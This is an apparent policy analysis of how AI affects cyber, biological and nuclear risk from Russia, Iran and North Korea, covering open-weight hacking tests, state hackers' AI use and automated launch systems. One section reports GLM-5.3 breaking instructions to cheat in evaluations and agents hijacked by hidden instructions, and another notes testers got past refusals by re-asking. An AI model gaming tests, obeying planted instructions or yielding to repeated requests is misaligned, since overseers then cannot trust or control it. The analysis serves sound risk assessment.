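The advisory dates DeepSeek's copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of copied models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, in August and September 2025. The general accusation doesn't depend on those dates. It is also hard to tell how much of any one model's ability came from copying and how much from the company's own research.

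The agencies treat all this as a threat to American companies, but for North Korea it is more of an opportunity, because the companies the agencies accuse publish the weights of many of their models. An ability that Anthropic or OpenAI sells only under supervision can pass into a Chinese model, which North Korea, like anyone else, can then download without having to attack either American company.

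Distillation has a limit, though, because a student model can learn only from the teacher's outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this may be why Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than the best American models. That is plausible, since closed models refuse many hacking requests, which leaves little to copy. But if this limit did hold Kimi K3 back, another Chinese company soon overcame it. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only four weeks after Kimi K3, having improved the model's hacking ability through further post-training.

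### What the published models can do in an attack

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test in which models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June, reached step 11 on average, while Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

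That single success came on a network with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended organisations by itself once somebody gave it a way in. In the other test, it had to build exploits for 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. It never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying.

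GLM-5.3 is better at this. When the makers of an open-source program fix a flaw, the corrected code is often public before users receive the update, and an attacker can compare the old code with the new to work out what was wrong. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 such fixes for Firefox. The model produced working attacks for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Skilled people could already do this, but few work that cheaply. A rush of repairs, like the one Project Glasswing produced, also gives attackers more to study.

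These models are cheap enough to run that an attacker could try many times. AISI estimates that a full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but an attacker with thousands of poorly defended targets may not need the best model.

Deceiving people takes even less computing power. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimates the computing power needed for disinformation, targeted phishing, cloned voices and faked images, basing the size of each campaign on real cases. All of them would run on ten Nvidia V100 chips, an old type that export controls don't cover and that an attacker could buy second-hand for a few thousand dollars. The estimate assumes models with fewer than 30 billion weights, and Puri admits that nobody has fully shown such models to be good enough. But they are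 improving fast. The model size needed to reach one fixed test score fell about tenfold in a year. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also found in 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics chip match the best models from a year earlier or less.

### What hackers from the three states have done with AI

The most detailed evidence about locally run models comes from a server that Genians, a South Korean security company, links to Kimsuky, a hacking group under North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau. In August 2026 Genians described months of logs from the server. The hackers had installed three programs for running open-weight models on their own machines: Ollama, GPT4All and Msty. Somebody had run Ollama, since the key files it creates when it first starts were present.

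They had also set up document search, in which a model searches a chosen set of files and answers questions from what it finds. For a group that steals documents faster than it can read them, this could be more useful than better malware. Other files on the server included speech recognition software, which could make stolen recordings searchable too, and components for building AI agents into the group's own programs.

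Genians places Kimsuky at the stage of research and learning. It found no sign that the group was training models, and it doesn't identify the models the hackers ran. Much of the evidence is Korean blog tutorials the hackers had saved. One hacker typed a question in Korean about how to turn off a reporting feature in Microsoft's antivirus program, translated it with Google Translate, and pasted the English into ChatGPT. The group still broke in by emailing people shortcut files disguised as documents, as it had for years. The only change was that AI now wrote many of the decoy documents. A year earlier, Genians had found suspected Kimsuky hackers using ChatGPT to forge identity cards for the same sort of email, Somatirtha reports in *North Korean Hackers Use ChatGPT to Forge South Korean Military IDs*.

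The clearest case of an open-weight model being used during an attack comes from Russia. In July 2025 Ukraine's government computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported a malicious program called LameHug and linked it, with moderate confidence, to the Russian military intelligence group APT28. LameHug sent written requests over the internet to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and ran the commands that came back, whereas most malware carries its commands with it. The model has 32 billion weights and would fit on a single 80-gigabyte chip. Any competent programmer could have written the commands, which listed a computer's details and copied its documents. The likely benefit of using a model was that antivirus programs had no fixed commands to recognise.

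The public evidence on Iran is mostly about closed models. In January 2025 Google reported that Iranian groups were the heaviest users of its Gemini model among the government-backed hackers it tracked. They used it to research targets and known security flaws and to write phishing messages.

### Faster work and new abilities

Nearly all of this is work these groups already did, now done faster. Kimsuky was writing false invitations to diplomats long before it had ChatGPT, and APT28 could steal documents without Qwen. Google's 2025 report likewise found that AI helped these groups work faster and in greater volume but gave them no breakthrough abilities. The added volume can still do a lot of harm, because a group that had time to try to deceive a hundred people a month may now be able to try ten thousand, in better English.

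North Korea's remote workers may be an exception, because AI gave some of them skills they lacked. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that some seemed unable to write code or hold a professional conversation without Claude, yet they were keeping technical jobs at large companies. They were using a closed model, but some open-weight models are now better than Claude was then, and no provider can cut off a user who has downloaded one.

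Another example would be a small hacking unit that had been unable to build a browser exploit and then built one with GLM-5.3. The tests show that this is possible. There is no public case of Russia, Iran or North Korea doing it, but most of the published cases predate GLM-5.3, whose weights had been available for only about three months by early December.

Public reports would probably miss it anyway. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can describe misuse because the requests pass through their servers, but they receive nothing from a model running on Kimsuky's own machine. Genians saw the local models only because the hackers kept them on the same server as their attacks, and LameHug's use of a model was visible because the program contained its requests to the model. If a more careful unit wrote an exploit with a local model and sent out only the finished exploit, the victim could hardly tell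 it from a human's work. Public reports therefore overrepresent closed models and careless hackers, and they probably underrepresent Russia's best units the most.

Some of the sources also have commercial interests. Genians sells software for detecting such attacks. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and Fasano and colleagues contrast Z.ai's weak safeguards with Claude's. On that point, though, the government testers broadly agree with Anthropic. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

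### Putting an untested model to work

A state could also do serious damage with a downloaded model by accident. A government at war or under sanctions has reasons to use a foreign model before understanding it. Its enemies are adapting within weeks, it can't hire the developer to help, and it may have few engineers who can test the model properly. Open-weight models also appeal to such a government because a foreign company can't switch them off, as it could a closed model.

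*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the testing company Irregular found GLM-5.3 violated its instructions in some evaluations. This was harmless in a test, but it might be dangerous if an agent ignored a restriction while managing a power grid. Outsiders can also hijack agents by hiding instructions in something the agents will read. CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to this than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. Kimsuky's document search is an obvious target, since anyone who expects the group to break in could leave a file with hidden instructions.

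Real cases so far are small. LameHug ran model-written commands on other people's computers, apparently with no human checking them first, so a bad answer could have deleted files that its makers wanted to steal. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that could find and choose targets by itself using an Nvidia module on a Chinese-made computer. How well Russia tested the drone's software is unknown. A drone that picks the wrong target can kill civilians, and a fleet could kill many, but far fewer than millions.

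No public evidence shows that any of the three governments has given a downloaded language model control of power grids, air defence or intelligence warnings. There are only forecasts of it. Security services that suspect foreign software of spying will not readily trust a Chinese or American model with a weapon, and an accident would probably hurt their own side first. The same worry applies to nuclear launch decisions, where far more is at stake.

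Reckless use would matter most if it let a dangerous model escape its operators' control. The leaders in AI could respond with stronger systems, but those would be only a few months ahead. Private users can be just as careless with the same model, so a government differs mainly in what it can connect the model to.

### What the three states add to cyber risk

Criminals can download the same models, and China has better hackers than Iran or North Korea and much more compute than either of them or Russia. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used Claude to target about 30 organisations, with AI doing 80–90% of the work. No publicly known use of AI by Russia, Iran or North Korea is as advanced. If all three stopped using AI, defenders would still face most of the attacks they face now.

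Official warnings don't show how much the remainder matters. AISI says April's jump in hacking ability prompted international calls to act, and the Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a warning in June. But the sensible response is much the same whoever the attacker is, so these warnings are a poor guide to how much danger each attacker poses.

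In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, an exploit taken from the National Security Agency, and anyone could download it. Microsoft had released a patch a month before. In May an attack called WannaCry used the exploit to spread around the world and disrupted British hospitals. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June Russian military intelligence used it in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread out of control and did about $10 billion of damage worldwide. Criminals had the same exploit and the same unpatched targets, but the two most destructive uses came from states covered by this report.

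The reason is probably motive. Criminals want victims who can pay, and China has mostly spied or kept its access to foreign networks in reserve. Russia is at war, Iran has been bombed, and North Korea has few economic ties to lose, so each may at some point prefer destruction to theft. Russia also already has access to American networks, and a model like Kimi K3 can't do much without such access. Lambert mentions a suspected theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance at the end of October, though he considers that industry a poor guide because hackers have always robbed it. Better hacking models would bring North Korea money long before they helped it cause a disaster.

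So these states probably add little to the number of attacks but rather more to the chance of a very destructive one, especially during a war. Causing a catastrophe would be much harder. NotPetya and WannaCry together killed few people, if any. An attacker would have to keep power or water off across a large region for weeks while engineers worked to restore it, and published tests of open-weight models come nowhere near showing that ability.

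## Whether AI makes state biological or chemical attack more likely

A biological weapon could kill far more people than any cyber attack has, and the American government believes that Russia and North Korea already have programmes to make such weapons. Those programmes would be dangerous even without AI, which adds to the danger only if it improves the weapons or makes their deliberate or accidental use more likely.

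### What governments accuse one another of

The State Department (2025), in its yearly review of arms control treaties, accused Russia and North Korea of breaching the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. It thinks Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and can now produce and deploy biological agents for a range of military purposes. The public evidence for this is thin, consisting mainly of Russia's secrecy and its costly renovation of a military institute that once worked on viruses for the Soviet programme. The department also thinks North Korea has been able to make biological weapons since at least the 1960s and can now genetically engineer organisms.

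The accusation against Iran is weaker. The department believes Iran still intends to do weapons research and could use legitimate medical work for it, but does not know whether Iran's leaders have ordered anyone to keep that option open. The biological part of the review mentions AI only in connection with China.

All three governments deny having such weapons programmes. Members of the treaty are supposed to exchange information about their biological work every year. Russia reports "nothing new to declare", North Korea has filed nothing since 1990, and Iran has admitted only to some defensive studies. In June, Russia's defence ministry said that newly declassified American documents supported its claims about military research at US-funded laboratories in Ukraine, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). The ministry cited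 a map of laboratories that studied diseases including plague and anthrax. Public health laboratories study these diseases too, so the map is weak evidence of military research.

Inspectors can't settle these disputes because the treaty gives them no powers, and SIPRI describes the 2025 talks on strengthening it as deadlocked over procedure. American accusations have a mixed record. In 1984 the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of cheating, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed in 1992 that the Soviet programme had existed, but American claims about Iraq in 2003 were wrong.

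Chemical weapons are better evidence of what governments are willing to do, because some governments have used them. *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath 2026) points out that they have killed thousands of people since 1993 despite a treaty banning them. The worst attack of that period was in 2013, when Syria's government killed hundreds of people, perhaps more than a thousand, near Damascus. In 2017 Kim Jong Un's half-brother died after two women smeared a nerve agent on his face at a Malaysian airport, and the United States blamed North Korea. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. The United States has also accused Russia of using chemical agents against Ukrainian soldiers. Russia and North Korea deny the accusations against them.

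Iran is best known as a victim of chemical weapons, since Iraqi attacks killed thousands of Iranians in the 1980s. But Rosa Hernández and Quinn (2022) reported in *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* that the State Department has accused Iran of breaching the Chemical Weapons Convention. North Korea never joined the convention.

If the accusations are right, Russia and North Korea are willing to poison particular people, and Russia is also willing to use chemicals on a battlefield. That is only weak evidence that either would try to kill a million people, because murdering an exile carries little risk of war.

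### Why tests on novices measure the wrong thing

A simple formula separates ability from intent:

chance of an attack = chance of being able to carry it out × chance of deciding to

In an example with invented numbers, a terrorist group has a 0.1% chance of being able to make a biological weapon and a 50% chance of using one if it could, so the chance of an attack is 0.05%. If AI makes the group ten times as likely to be able to make one, the chance of an attack also rises tenfold, to 0.5%.

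If a state has a 90% chance of having a usable weapon and a 0.1% chance of deciding to use it, the chance of an attack is 0.09%. Should AI raise the state's chance of having a usable weapon to 95%, the chance of an attack rises only to 0.095%. But if AI makes the leaders twice as likely to order an attack, perhaps because they expect to escape blame, it doubles to 0.18%.

Most research on AI and biological weapons measures how much a model helps a novice, which is the right measure for assessing the risk from terrorist groups. To assess the risk from a state with trained scientists, researchers would need to know how much AI helps experts and how it affects leaders' decisions.

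*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest laboratory study of novices. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and AI models with the companies' safety filters turned off, while the other half could use only the internet. Everyone attempted tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

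Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. The models often gave wrong answers on the hardest design work, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

AI may still have helped. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

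The trial implies even less about states. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, which a government already has. They suggest that novices did badly partly because they couldn't recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. A trained scientist can do both, and other researchers have reported that AI speeds up experts' work, so an expert might get more out of the same model. But an expert also has much less to learn, and no public trial shows which effect is larger in a weapons programme.

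Participants in the trial also mostly used old models, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, which are far behind those on sale in December 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

Anthropic's recent assessments are more useful here because they separate known weapons from novel ones. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's safety tests, the company treated the model as having reached its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that in November Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be still below its higher threshold, for help with novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that the tests would warn of a sudden jump in capability.

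The lower threshold matters most for amateurs, since a state with a decades-old programme can presumably make the known weapons already. Such a state would gain more from a model past the higher threshold, which could help it make a new weapon that its enemies had prepared no defence against. If Anthropic is right, none of its models has passed that threshold yet. If one did, Russia or North Korea might be able to download an equivalent within months.

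### What restrains a government, and what might not

Fear of retaliation seems to have deterred chemical attack in the past. Iraq used chemical weapons in the 1980s against Iran and its own Kurdish population, neither of which could retaliate with anything comparable, but did not use them against the American-led coalition in 1991. North Korea has nuclear weapons to discourage retaliation, but it could hardly count on a chemical or biological war staying limited. In September it warned that American and South Korean cooperation against weapons of mass destruction could provoke a nuclear response (Reddy, 2026, *North Korea warns US-ROK WMD cooperation could trigger nuclear response*).

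A government that spreads a contagious disease also risks infecting its own people. An epidemic that began in Seoul could easily reach North Korea, whose health system is much weaker than the South's. Chemical weapons, and diseases that don't spread between people, avoid this risk but would kill fewer people. Governments therefore have the most reason to fear using the weapons most likely to cause a catastrophe. AI could weaken this restraint if it helped a state develop a vaccine in secret, though vaccinating a whole population would be hard to hide and would warn the enemy.

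Most of these weapons aren't much use in battle either. Soldiers can wear protective equipment, diseases take days to act, and missiles or drones do more predictable damage, so a state that wanted to win a war would usually have better options.

Threats of retaliation might do little to deter a government on the point of collapse, because its leaders may expect to die whatever they do. The most recent case is mildly reassuring. Syria's Assad government had used chemical weapons many times, but it made no known last-minute attack when it fell in December 2024. Assad was able to flee to Moscow, though, whereas Kim Jong Un might have nowhere to go. Collapse can also leave laboratories unguarded and scientists unpaid. After the Soviet Union broke up, Western governments paid for civilian research by former weapons scientists, partly to stop other states from hiring them.

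An accident at a military laboratory can kill people even if the state never decides to attack. In 1979 anthrax escaped from one in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat for more than a decade.

A case this autumn shows how hard it still is to get information from Russia. *Russian anti-plague institute employee dies of pneumonia of unknown etiology, raising concerns* (Du, 2026) cites media reports that a researcher at an institute in Irkutsk broke a test tube of plague bacteria on 25 September. The researcher later died of pneumonia. Russian officials denied there had been an accident and said tests had found nothing connected with the researcher's work. *Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague* (Young, 2026) reports that officials had nonetheless monitored nearly 200 contacts at first, and that the World Health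 Organization wanted to know why. In October the United States warned Moscow that its silence ran counter to its health obligations, according to *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (Political Wire, 2026). Russia's anti-plague institutes do important work against natural outbreaks, but they also supported the Soviet weapons programme.

None of this involved AI. But if AI gives a laboratory more ideas to test, the laboratory will probably do more experiments. At the same accident rate, twice as many dangerous experiments would mean about twice as many accidents. Nobody has measured this effect in a weapons programme, and AI could also make laboratories safer. Still, this is a more plausible way for AI to raise the risk from a state than a chatbot teaching the state's scientists to make a weapon.

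### Whether AI would help a state escape blame

AI might affect a leader's decision mainly by changing how easily the state could deny an attack. Lieber and Press argued that no state would give terrorists a nuclear bomb because investigators could easily trace the attack to its sponsor.

After a disease outbreak, investigators must first establish that there was an attack. Suppose they have a 60% chance of recognising an epidemic as deliberate, then a 90% chance of finding the group responsible, and then a 90% chance of finding its sponsor. They would identify the government about 49% of the time. Nobody could mistake a nuclear explosion for a natural event, so only the last two steps apply and the chance rises to 81%. A 49% chance of a devastating response should still frighten most leaders, but it's a weaker deterrent than the one Lieber and Press described.

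Even an obvious biological attack can take years to solve. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people. Some officials at first suspected Iraq. The FBI took almost seven years to name its suspect, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. The case also supports the objection that terrorists might steal a weapon from a careless government, because a government that would probably notice a missing bomb might not notice an employee taking a small sample.

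AI could make investigators less certain who carried out an attack, because more groups would be capable of it. If only states can carry out a sophisticated attack, its sophistication points to a state. Suppose investigators initially think a state is 20 times as likely as a terrorist group to be responsible, so they are about 95% confident it was a state. If AI makes terrorists ten times as likely to manage such an attack, a state is only twice as likely to be responsible, and their confidence falls to 67%. This would happen only if AI gave terrorists that ability, and the trial of mid-2025 models did not find that it did.

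An attacker could also use AI to support a false story about who was responsible. Chan worries about terrorists who make an attack look like the work of another country, and a government could do the same. Russia has spent years making claims about American laboratories in Ukraine, and it could blame them for a suspicious outbreak nearby. AI would make it easier to forge documents and invent witnesses to support that accusation.

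Investigators can also use AI to search intercepted messages, and researchers have trained models to predict which laboratory engineered a piece of DNA. But an attacker might tamper with such tools or learn to mislead them. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* raises this danger for AI systems that monitor compliance with the biological weapons treaty. AI's overall effect on attribution is uncertain, and a leader deciding whether to attack would have to guess what American intelligence agencies could find out.

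No government is publicly confirmed to have given a terrorist group a biological weapon. Iran has supplied Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, with thousands of rockets and missiles but, as far as is publicly known, no biological weapons. A sponsor would have to worry that its role might be exposed, that the group might choose its own target, or that the group might start an epidemic that reached the sponsor's own cities.

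Passing on an AI model would be easier to deny but would help less. A group can already download good models, so a government would help only if it supplied a better one, such as a stolen frontier model without its safeguards. If the novices in the trial lacked practical skill more than information, a terrorist group would gain most from trained people, materials and a place to work, which are also what ordinary intelligence work is best at tracing.

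## Whether weaker nuclear powers would automate launch decisions

Russia and North Korea already have weapons that could kill millions of people within an hour. AI could make those weapons more dangerous, even without improving them, by changing how a government decides to launch them. In the worst case, a government that fears losing its arsenal in a surprise attack lets a computer fire it. That would not require a frontier model or any other language model. The Soviet Union had most of the necessary machinery in the 1980s, so the fact that Russia and North Korea are far behind in AI gives the rest of the world little protection.

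### What a leader can do about a disarming strike

An arsenal deters a nuclear attack only if some of it would survive and somebody could still order its use. This ability to retaliate is called a second-strike capability. The United States has one because its missile submarines are very hard to find. North Korea has perhaps 60 warheads, and only Kim Jong Un can order their use. Its enemies might destroy its launchers on the ground or kill Kim before he could give the order (a decapitation strike).

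A leader with this worry has several options, all with drawbacks. Moving missiles around on trucks makes them harder to hit, but also harder to guard and to reach with orders. Letting officers launch if they lose contact with the capital requires trusting them. Launching on warning, before any enemy missile lands, requires trusting radars and satellites and deciding within minutes. Automating the launch decision avoids the delay and the need to trust officers, but it also removes anyone who might notice a mistake.

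Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argued in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that the more a government fears for its ability to retaliate, the more attractive it will find risky options such as automation. They expected countries that feel secure, such as the United States, to see little benefit in automation. They also thought it might appeal to rulers who fear a coup, mainly in dictatorships, because it would let a few trusted people control the whole arsenal.

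### How fear changes the choice

A leader who thought about this coldly would automate if

fall in the yearly chance of a disarming strike × cost of being disarmed > yearly chance of a false launch × cost of a false launch

A disarming strike and the retaliation after a false launch would probably both kill the leader and end the regime. The two outcomes are then about equally bad for the leader, who only has to compare how likely each one is.

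Suppose, using invented numbers, that an automated launch system has a 0.1% chance each year of firing by mistake, and that owning one halves the chance of a disarming strike because enemies know they could not escape retaliation. A government should then want the system only if it puts the yearly chance of such a strike, without the system, above 0.2%. At 2%, the system would remove a full percentage point of risk, ten times what it adds. At 0.01%, it would remove only 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of what it adds. Two intelligence services could easily disagree about whether their country's risk is above or below 0.2%.

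Automation looks even better in a crisis. If the leader sees a 10% chance of attack in the coming week, switching the machine on for that week gains five percentage points. Even if the crisis made a false launch 100 times as likely as in an ordinary week, the risk of one would be only about 0.2%. So a government might sensibly reject automation in peacetime and still build the machine for emergencies.

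But automation also has to be better than the alternatives, such as delegating launch decisions to officers. Suppose delegation would cut the frightened government's risk from 2% to 1.05%, with a 0.02% chance of a false launch. Its net gain would be 0.93 percentage points, slightly more than automation's 0.90. If the leader also sees a 0.2% yearly chance that an officer will turn the weapons against the regime, delegation's net gain falls to 0.73 points, and automation becomes the better option. Delegation is therefore a decent substitute for automation if the ruler trusts the army, but it may not be otherwise.

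The calculation uses the leader's beliefs about an attack, which may be badly wrong, and counts only the leader's own losses. A mistaken launch could kill millions of people elsewhere, so a risk that seems acceptable to North Korea's leader may be terrible for everyone else.

### What Perimeter did

The closest known system to an automated nuclear launch is the Soviet Perimeter, often nicknamed the Dead Hand. Former Soviet officers disagree about the details, but Horowitz and colleagues describe the basic steps. Leaders would activate the system in a crisis. Sensors would then monitor for the light, radiation, tremors and pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If they detected any, the system would check whether it could still communicate with the General Staff, the military's central headquarters. If no order to stop arrived within a set time, between about 15 minutes and an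 hour, launch authority would pass to the duty officers in an underground bunker. They would fire rockets that flew over the country, transmitting launch codes to missile silos.

The machinery therefore transferred the authority to launch, but a human officer still had to use that authority. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes another human step at the start. In peacetime, Soviet weapons could not physically carry out a launch order. The leaders first had to send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a later order and allowed a reserve command post to act if the leadership was lost.

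It is still unknown how much freedom the officers at that post had. In the 1980s Soviet officials discussed a fully automatic mode, which they would have switched on during a crisis after warning the enemy. According to documents that Podvig cites, the idea got too little support from Soviet leaders, and the system never operated that way.

Former Soviet officers said Perimeter was meant to influence their own leaders, which would explain why the Soviet Union didn't tell the United States about it, even though a secret threat can't deter an enemy. If retaliation was certain even after their deaths, the leaders had less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning. On this account, Perimeter made a mistaken launch less likely. It also responded to nuclear explosions, which are much harder to misidentify than a radar signal.

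Perimeter probably still exists. The blog Russian Defense Policy quotes a retired general, Viktor Yesin, as saying that it works and that Russia has improved it. Russian doctrine has meanwhile expanded the kinds of warning that can justify nuclear use. The 2020 version allowed nuclear use on reliable data that ballistic missiles had been launched at Russia or its allies, and the 2024 version extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks the wording may be meant to make an attacker less certain, and does not take it as proof that Russia prefers to launch on warning.

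Russia has less need than North Korea for desperate measures such as automated launch, because its arsenal is much larger. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Russia would have more reason to automate if it came to believe that American AI could find its submarines, as Hendrycks suggested.

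Russia has also applied automation to the weapon itself. Poseidon, also called Status-6, is an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead. At its reported top speed it would take more than a day and a half to reach New York, and a war might have ended by then. If the torpedo can receive messages on the way, its operators might be able to recall it, but an enemy might also be able to interfere with it. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that it could choose its own targets.

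### North Korea's 2022 law

In September 2022 North Korea passed a law on its nuclear forces. Under this law, if an attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately" according to a plan decided in advance. North Korea is thus warning the United States and South Korea that killing Kim would not stop a nuclear launch. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* interprets the provision as a response to decapitation strikes, which the two countries have rehearsed in joint exercises.

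North Korea's law uses the word "automatically" but doesn't mention a computer. The word could mean that officers must carry out a plan without waiting for a further order, which is delegation. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) point out in *Out of the Loop* that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also delegated launch authority in some circumstances. It could also be that only the wording has changed, since a law can announce a policy without any officer having the codes. A machine launch would need sensors, software and a connection to the missiles, and no public evidence shows that North Korea has built such a system.

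The same law gives Kim sole authority over nuclear use. It also set up a command body to assist him, but that body's role will probably be very nominal, according to APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*. North Korea revised its constitution in March 2026 and published the text in November. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) reports that the revision strengthens Kim's authority over the nuclear forces. Kim seems reluctant to share this power with officers, but holding so much of it himself makes killing him the obvious way to disable the arsenal.

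Delegating launch authority would be dangerous even without automation. According to CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, the law also permits nuclear use when an attack on important strategic targets is imminent. An officer who lost contact with Pyongyang during a crisis would have to guess whether the cause was an American missile or a power cut. A simple machine set to launch when communications failed would launch in either case. North Korea has no known early-warning satellites that could help distinguish the two, and this year's attacks on Iran are unlikely to have eased North Korean leaders' fear of a surprise attack.

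### Whether automation makes a threat more believable

A leader might also automate launch decisions to win concessions from an enemy. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a country that can retaliate isn't very believable, because carrying it out would be suicidal. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A computer programmed to launch could make a nuclear threat believable in the same way, since it would launch even when a person might back down.

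*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested this idea with three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at military or civilian targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin kept the final decision to launch. In the other, Russia's AI would launch automatically when its early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order.

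In the first experiment, in September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one version of the threat. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance that Russia would carry it out 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read about the ordinary threat did, and the chance of an accidental launch more than 13 points higher. About 20% of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9% of the others. The automated threat didn't make people significantly more afraid of Russia in general, or more willing to spend money on defence.

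The first experiment may have exaggerated the effect, because Schwartz and Horowitz told participants outright that "a computer—rather than Putin" would decide. They removed that line for the second experiment, which they ran in February 2024 with about 1,060 members of the public. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

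The third experiment, in October 2024, involved 117 Members of Parliament. Because the sample was small, each MP saw both versions, in random order. MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated (p ≈ 0.02). But they thought the two threats equally believable, at about 39%, and their views of the risk of an accident did not differ significantly.

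| | First public sample | Second public sample | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Was the automated threat more believable? | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No |
| Did it make people readier to back down? | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Did it seem likelier to cause an accident? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | Not significantly |

The MPs' answers are hard to explain. If automation works by making a threat more believable, they should not have been more willing to give in to the automated threat, because they found it no more believable than the other one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated threat and wanted to avoid the worst outcome, or that they thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The result could also be due to chance, which would produce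 at least one result this strong about 6% of the time across three independent questions. The MPs could also compare the two versions directly and may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

In the experiments, participants were told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the automated launch system was on, but a real government couldn't easily prove this to an enemy. Russia wouldn't share its launch software, since an enemy might find a flaw in it, and Russia would have good reason to bluff. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), their later summary of the work, Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a target might back down even if it were only partly convinced. They think a claim to have automated launch would be more plausible from a government that was losing a war or was known to distrust its own military.

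The machine in the experiments was also far more dangerous than Perimeter. It would have launched on a report of missiles or aircraft, before anything had exploded, and early-warning systems can easily get such reports wrong. A government that wanted to frighten its enemies into giving up Estonia would have to choose a trigger like this, because a system that responds only to a nuclear attack would not frighten them enough.

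### Why governments may keep the decision

Most leaders will probably never let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. Politicians who have spent their lives acquiring control dislike giving it up, and armed forces are cautious with nuclear weapons. The best evidence is that Soviet leaders considered automatic launch and rejected it, even though they feared an American first strike and had engineers who could build the system. Horowitz and colleagues expected most nuclear powers to avoid further automation of command, but thought a state might be an exception if it feared losing its ability to retaliate or was unusually willing to take risks.

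North Korea could be such an exception, but it also has a strong reason not to automate. If a fault in an automated system launched one missile at Seoul or Los Angeles, the regime would probably fall within a day. Kim could get most of the deterrent benefit by delegating launch authority to a few officers, if he could find ones he trusted.

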